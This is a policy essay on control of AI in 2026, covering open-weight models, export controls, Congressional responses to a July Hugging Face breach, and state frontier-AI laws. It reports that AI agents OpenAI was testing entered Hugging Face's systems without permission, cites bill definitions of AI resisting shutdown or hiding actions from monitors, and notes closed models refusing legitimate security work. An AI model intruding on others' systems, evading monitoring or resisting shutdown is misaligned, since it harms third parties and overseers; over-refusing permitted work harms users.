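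Switzerland has gained more control. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of models trained from scratch on a public supercomputer in Lugano. They published the weights and code and documented the training data. The Swiss can train the next version themselves, so no foreign developer can withhold it, but they still depend on Nvidia for the supercomputer's chips. The largest Apertus model also has only 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3. It is much better suited to translation or routine public services than to defence against the newest cyberattacks.

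Other countries spread their risk across suppliers. Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately build on both American and Chinese ones. Singapore's SEA-LION family has versions based on Google's Gemma and on Qwen. If one supplier stops publishing models, the developers can continue with the other, but they would be stuck if both stopped. Ethiopia lost bargaining power in telecoms by relying on one supplier. It let the Chinese company ZTE build its national network with Chinese state credit, then had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some of that power.

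Brookings (2026) recommends a similar approach, "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependence at each layer and diversifies where it can. Countries might also deter a cut-off by controlling something AI companies need, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market. Stanford FSI cautions that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because the companies would then find other sources.

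The more ambitious plan is a "third stack", in which middle powers combine open models with varied hardware and pool their purchasing. They would have to agree on common standards, and Washington could offer each of them a separate deal to keep them apart. Stanford FSI suggests that the United States might instead guarantee access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. Many countries doubt that it would keep such a promise, and the June shut-off probably increased that doubt.

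### The July letter and Amodei's reply

More than 230 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's public letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The letter does not mention China, though the Trump administration was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models.

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and create competition in models, cloud services, chips and applications. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one provider. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because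 a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask the government to expand access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips out. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish open models, and Uber and Zoom presumably want cheap ones. OpenAI and Google also signed, although their best models are closed. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing.

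Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. That fear applies whether or not the model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and go only to the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models won't reliably do what people intend. Open weights may make this worse, because it is hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use. But he thinks barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals.

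He supports three other measures:

- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests before release. To be effective the testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

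Anthropic sells closed models and loses business when customers choose cheap open ones. The first two measures would hold back its Chinese competitors, although mandatory testing would also apply to Anthropic.

Amodei and the signatories agree that open weights increase competition and customers' control, and both want targeted legal remedies for illegitimate distillation. They mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories expect it to, as it often has with open-source software. Amodei doubts this for biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus but a defence could take years. He may well be right about biology and the signatories about software, in which case neither has a general argument for or against openness.

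Mandatory testing would also affect control, because a regulator that could fail a model would have power over the next open release. The signatories themselves favour evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers based on a risk assessment, which would give developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### China's draft export controls

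Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing has more power than Washington to stop the supply. In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Wire China reports that the options included barring public release. On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

According to Rong, the draft would make a large model a restricted technology if it used at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Restriction would mean control over licensing the technology abroad, selling it, or installing an unpublished model on foreign servers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.

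The controls exempt technology that is already public, including through open-source releases, so they don't cover the published versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, though both models exceed 2 trillion parameters. A successor of the same size would be unpublished until its release, so its developer would presumably need permission first. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and that companies had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. The consultation ran until 15 November.

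So far the Chinese government has let releases continue. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account affiliated with state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The commerce ministry describes the revision of export controls as routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

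People outside China have read more into the draft. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats it as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), makes the more modest claim that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow of open models, but is not doing so.

The modest reading fits the evidence better, because China has good reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for. They expect Beijing to release basic models freely, review frontier ones, and keep the most sensitive at home. Foreigners would then have plenty of models for routine work but no assurance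 of getting the best.

### American restrictions

The US government can slow the next Chinese release by limiting the computing power available to train it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance against Chinese companies using overseas subsidiaries to obtain advanced American chips. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reports that the guidance covered future purchases and let existing data centres continue operating. A Chinese lab can also rent time on someone else's chips, and Washington has since moved to restrict this remote use. These rules don't mention open weights, but they could mean a longer wait for an Austrian insurer that plans to use K3's successor.

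Restricting the models themselves is harder. Over the summer the US administration reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and adding Moonshot to the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. By 21 October China's commerce ministry was objecting to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology but would not by itself stop anyone from downloading its K3 model.

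Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. The restrictions Congress has passed, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon, apply to the government's own purchases and systems. Khawam (2026) argues in another Lawfare article, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The large cloud providers are an obvious candidate, since most users of a model like K3 would depend on them.

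A rule against hosting Chinese models could therefore stop many businesses from using them even if the weights remained available. American customers would lose a cheap alternative, and many would go back to closed American models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open models. Foreign organisations with their own servers could keep using the Chinese models, as could criminals. Control over access would become more concentrated inside the United States and change much less elsewhere.

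An attack that used an open-weight model would make such a rule far more likely, and it might lead the Chinese government to hold back its next models too. Anyone who wanted an alternative to the closed American models would then have to rely on models that people had already downloaded or could train themselves.

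## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the response in Washington

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Some security experts had predicted that governments would act on AI only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Members of Congress responded to the breach with bills, inquiries and a hearing, but none of the bills had become law by 5 December.

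### A bill to shut models down

The first reactions conflicted. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety testing and incident disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that closed models often refuse legitimate security work. His company had investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because American models kept blocking its requests.

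Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that the United States should therefore support open models as good as China's. Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and said, "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them". Lohn's proposal would disperse the power to run a capable model, while the restrictions Trager expected would consolidate it and give governments a larger role in cyber defence.

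On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first reported the breach. The sponsors evidently had their proposal ready before the breach became public, which fits Kingdon's account of how policy solutions are often developed before the problems they are attached to.

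The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would at first cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that ignored an order could owe $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

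The July breach might not have qualified, because the definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But the department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that another company's computers are not a controlled environment.

The bill would centralise the power to cut off access, and Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. So Lieu was proposing to give a new emergency power to a president of the other party. In August he said that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

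### The Senate in September

The Senate became much more active in the second week of September, about eight weeks after the breach became public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation, saying that AI companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also describes a bill that Bernie Sanders and Casar announced that week. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

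The most promising negotiations involved the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), they were discussing a legal "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The federal government would be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*,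 2026).

This draft would have centralised power by letting the federal government stop a model before its release and by taking away some of the states' power to write rules.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described arguments over how far the bill should go. The House planned to meet for only one more week before the November elections, which made agreement harder. Meanwhile, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

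### The hearing and the lawsuit

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate unchecked, because its government censors the internet so heavily.

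This argument did not follow party lines, so partisan polarization can't fully explain why the Senate was stuck. An agreement with China might answer Peters and Ernst. In September, seventeen senators asked President Trump to negotiate one with Xi Jinping, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Such an agreement would leave the main decisions about frontier AI to two national governments.

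Hawley preferred to make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that state laws on negligence and defective products might already allow this. He wanted Congress to go further and consider strict liability when an AI agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault. Ohm told Liu that without a new law, the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

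The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's law against unauthorised access to computers. LASST wants an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, but a private group would have obtained it under state law, without help from Congress or the president.

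In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She had earlier said that scientists at the national laboratories should test the most powerful models.

| Measure | What it would centralise | Result by 5 December |
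|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdowns, under the Department of Homeland Security | Not law |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's draft | Decisions on releases, and rules on some catastrophic risks | Not law; talks stalled in September |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Permission to develop advanced AI, under a federal regulator | Not law |
| Cantwell's framework | Testing of advanced models | Not law |
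| Senate inquiries and hearing | Information, but no power over models | No new legal duties |
| LASST lawsuit | Nothing in Washington; a California court could restrict OpenAI | Filed on 29 September |

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November, though Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. From January they will chair the committees and control subpoenas, and they will have more reason than Republicans to investigate the administration. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has already promised to investigate the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). His complaint is about their dealings with Nvidia, but the same department and secretary ordered the June restrictions on Anthropic.

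New laws will be harder to pass. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation.

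A president has more reason to veto a bill that limits his powers than one that adds to them. The new Congress may therefore find it easier to create a shutdown power than to restrict the power the Commerce Department has already used. Trump might still veto both, since his administration prefers to regulate AI lightly.

Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should lead on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a Senate select committee on AI. Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, proposes a joint committee of both chambers and a stronger role for existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The choice could affect which department gains power. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which would have enforced parts of the Klobuchar draft, while Lieu's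 bill would put homeland security officials in charge.

### What a stalled Congress does not stop

Gridlock in Congress blocks new statutes, but the executive branch can still issue orders under existing ones. This is the weakest point in the argument that a divided Congress keeps power from being centralised. By the time Lieu introduced his bill, the Commerce Department had already forced one company to switch off two models without asking Congress for anything.

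The bill would have put more conditions on a shutdown than the department faced in June. A covered incident would have to happen first, whereas the June directive followed a report that researchers had got around a safeguard. The homeland security secretary would have to consult two other officials and explain each order to Congress. Lutnick did not explain the June directive to Anthropic, and no other department had to review it. Under the bill, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and then go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered.

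The bill leaves export-control law unchanged, so even if it had passed, an administration could still have used an export order if that were easier. With the bill stalled, the government has only export orders, which have fewer safeguards than the method in the bill.

Export controls are a clumsy way to stop a dangerous model, though. A company that could verify its users' nationality could have obeyed the June directive and kept serving Americans. If a model got out of control inside an American lab with no foreign staff, there would probably be no export to control. Lieu's bill would fill that gap, which gridlock has so far left open.

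Presidents have other emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over some communications facilities during a war or threat of war. Congress did not write either law with AI models in mind, and a company would probably dispute any attempt to apply them to its models.

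The history of export controls shows how much a president can do with emergency powers while Congress is deadlocked. The main export-control statute lapsed in 1994 and, apart from a brief revival, stayed lapsed until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

### How to limit an executive order

Courts can stop an order that has no basis in law. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided not to. An export order is harder to challenge because it rests on the 2018 law, which also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action.

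A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption as a restriction on free speech. A panel of appeals judges agreed with him in 1999. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. But lawsuits are slow. Judge Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic came six months after the first measures, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. A judge can suspend an order before a final ruling, though many will hesitate if the government says lives are at risk.

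The Commerce Department could limit itself by publishing the test it uses for dangerous models, letting other departments review each letter, and giving every order an expiry date. A later secretary could drop these rules, but Congress could make them permanent and settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

Such a law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued. Legislators would have a better chance if they attached limits to a spending or defence bill that the president needed.

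When an executive power has an expiry date, gridlock in Congress can end it. Section 702, the surveillance power behind PRISM, lapsed in June because Congress could not agree to renew it. The 2018 export-control law has no expiry date, so the department can keep using it even when Congress is deadlocked. If a shutdown law expired after two years, officials would have to return to Congress and defend how they had used it.

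### Whether the breach was a fair test

The breach may have been too small to show what Congress would do after a disaster. It affected one company directly and barely disturbed most people's lives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted by Kahn and Forlini, thought it might not lead to regulation by itself but might in combination with the alarm over Mythos. Even the September talks were motivated in large part by Coxon's resignation, according to people familiar with them cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

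Interest in federal power also grew after the breach. In July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation, but by 9 September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Republicans and Democrats co-sponsored the shutdown bill, and senators from both parties discussed letting the government block releases. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, but few were trying to reduce it.

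These months still give the gridlock view some support. Legislators in both parties were alarmed, a leading developer was asking for rules, and several proposals were ready, yet Congress did not pass even a narrow law. But the unfinished drafts will be available after the next incident, as the oil-spill bills were after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The Klobuchar draft would have displaced some state laws, so a Congress that revived it in a hurry after a disaster could centralise control much more than the oil-spill law did, which let states keep stricter rules.

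## State laws that follow when Congress does not act

When Congress began arguing about the Hugging Face breach, California's law on frontier AI had been in force for six months, New York had passed a similar one, and the governor of Illinois had just signed a third. States often legislate on a technology before Congress does, as they did on data breaches and consumer privacy. In both cases, a scandal helped spread the idea from one state to others.

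### Breach notification, from one state to fifty

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including legislators. The employees did not hear about it for weeks. That September California became the first state to require companies and public agencies to tell people when somebody steals their data. The law, which took effect in July 2003, covers unencrypted records that combine a name with, for example, a Social Security number.

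California's breach notification law became famous in February 2005. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to insurers and employers, had sold some to criminals posing as small businesses. It notified about 35,000 Californians, as their state's law required, but at first notified nobody else. Attorneys general in other states demanded the same treatment for their residents, and the company then notified about 110,000 more people. More than twenty states passed notification laws that year, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to have one.

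California's law also made the scandal public. ChoicePoint had no general duty to tell anyone outside California, so without that law the public might never have learned of the theft.

Congress considered bills for a national rule throughout this period. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate did not. Apart from rules for particular sectors, such as health care, the United States still relies on fifty different state laws. For example, Florida gives a company 30 days to notify people, while Texas gives it 60.

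Dispersing the power to write rules to fifty states did not disperse control over the data. In 2008 Reed Elsevier, which already owned the data broker LexisNexis, bought ChoicePoint for about $4 billion. The notification laws probably had little to do with the purchase, and they did not prevent it.

### Consumer privacy after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, was already collecting signatures to put a privacy law on California's November ballot. After the scandal, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the measure. Mactaggart submitted more than 600,000 signatures and offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed a similar law. Companies preferred this route because legislators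 can amend an ordinary statute more easily than one approved by voters.

The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously on 28 June 2018, the last day on which Mactaggart could withdraw his ballot initiative. The law lets people see what data a company holds on them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it.

Other states moved more slowly than they had in 2005. None passed a comparably broad law until Virginia did in 2021. By the end of 2025, 19 states had one, or 20 counting Florida's, which mainly covers very large companies.

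Most of these states followed Virginia's text, which is easier on business than California's. Reuters reported in 2021 that the senator who sponsored Virginia's bill had received the original draft from an Amazon lobbyist. So a company that dislikes one state's law can help write another's, and the version other states copy may not be the strictest.

### Why the federal privacy bills failed

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Both votes against it came from California Democrats. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws, including much of California's. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House and also from California, said it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and she never brought it to a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired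 the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

Cantwell and the Republican who chaired the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill included preemption of state laws, which Republicans wanted, and a right for individuals to sue, which Democrats wanted. House Republican leaders disliked the right to sue, and California's officials still disliked the preemption. In June the drafters deleted a section that advocacy groups had especially valued, which would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required basic AI governance, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and the committee cancelled its meeting on the bill shortly before the scheduled start.

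Preemption was one of the disputes over a federal privacy law, and it gets harder to settle as states pass their own laws. A weak federal law would have added to Californians' protection before their state passed its privacy law in 2018, but afterward preemption would have reduced it, so their representatives had a reason to prefer no bill. Each new state law gives another delegation a reason to resist preemption and gives companies another reason to push for a single national rule.

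### The moratorium and the order of December 2025

The fight over preempting state AI laws began before most states had any. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Senators tried to save the provision by cutting the period to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again.

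President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were more than "minimally burdensome". He also directed the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

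The order can't overturn a state law, but it can make one expensive to defend, and a state that relies on federal grants may decide that its law is not worth the risk. Even so, state legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the state to the Associated Press as "pretty independent."

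### What the state AI laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the frontier laws. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report problems (Center Forward, 2026).

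New York's RAISE Act was at first rather different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought it close to California's text. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois used much the same definitions in SB 315 but added a requirement for an independent audit. No other American jurisdiction requires one, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

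Colorado's law instead regulates the use of AI in decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and health care, regardless of the model's size.

| Law | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
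| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due in 72 hours and a new state oversight office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with reports due in 72 hours and independent audits | Signed on 6 July 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell people when automated technology helps to make an important decision about them; explain adverse results; offer correction and human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

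The three frontier laws mostly require developers to disclose information. None requires a licence or lets a state order a company to switch off a model. States have gained some power to write rules, but very little over who may run a model. *Regulating the Frontier*, from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

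California's breach law suggests that disclosure can matter a great deal after an incident. SB 53 is less likely to lead to another case like ChoicePoint, because developers report incidents to a state emergency office instead of the people affected. Many near misses would also go unreported. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, though they include a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

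### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed its original AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It was the first broad state law against "algorithmic discrimination", and it would have made companies assess their systems for bias and take steps to prevent it. Business groups objected from the start. Legislators couldn't agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed its start date from February to June 2026.

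On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law compelled speech and forced companies to take account of race and sex. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement in which Colorado's attorney general promised not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

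Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, the new version, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the detailed impact assessments, and mainly requires notices, explanations and a chance to appeal. For the first three years, companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many industries are exempt and that residents can't sue.

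Dunne attributes the rollback or narrowing of laws in several states, including Colorado, to the December order. The timing fits, but in Colorado the federal lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Governor Polis already wanted. LexBlog notes that he asked for revisions when he signed the original law in 2024. He also convened a working group in autumn 2025, before the order, and had supported the ten-year moratorium. Illinois still passed its law, which the governor and both parties in the legislature supported.

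No court has decided whether Colorado could have enforced the old law. The replacement makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review, though McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. The attorney general proposed rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). He has to finish the rules before the new law takes effect in January.

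### Preemption in the federal bills

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar state laws about developing AI, but not about using it, for three years. In return, Congress would adopt most of what California, New York and Illinois required. According to Roll Call, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

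Rules about development are also hard to distinguish from rules about use. Suppose a state requires chatbots to respond safely to teenagers who mention suicide. The law concerns a product on sale to the public, so it looks like a rule about use. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a developer could argue that the state is regulating development, and a court would have to decide.

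Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill targets the three state frontier laws. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, but could keep general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. This restriction is narrower than the June clause but may last longer, since the summary mentions no expiry date.

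Even if a state lost the power to write these rules, its attorney general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill would also change the federal government's powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground, so the bill would partly prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls as it did in June. An administration could still cite a different reason, such as the risk of Chinese military intelligence getting access.

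Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the July bill after objecting to the draft, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

On 19 November, two weeks after the midterms, the sponsors of both main House proposals moved towards allowing stronger state laws. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep such laws, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026)). The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident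 reports and create a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement of most AI rules for ten years |
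| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No enforcement of laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | No enforcement of state laws on certain catastrophic risks |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | States may keep stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Federal minimum; states may go further |

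None of these proposals is law, but in eighteen months the leading ones went from suspending nearly all state AI rules to leaving the stronger rules alone. The Hugging Face breach explains at most part of this change, because the July bill, introduced just after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, kept its preemption clause. The election and months of objections from the states' defenders probably mattered more.

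### How many rule-makers a patchwork really has

Even if every state passes its own AI law, one state can end up making most of the decisions because the others copy its text. State frontier AI laws already share definitions, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same focus on published safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. Copying saves small legislatures from having to write technical rules and makes compliance easier for companies. But a mistake in California's text, such as a threshold that misses a dangerous model, will be repeated in the states that copy it.

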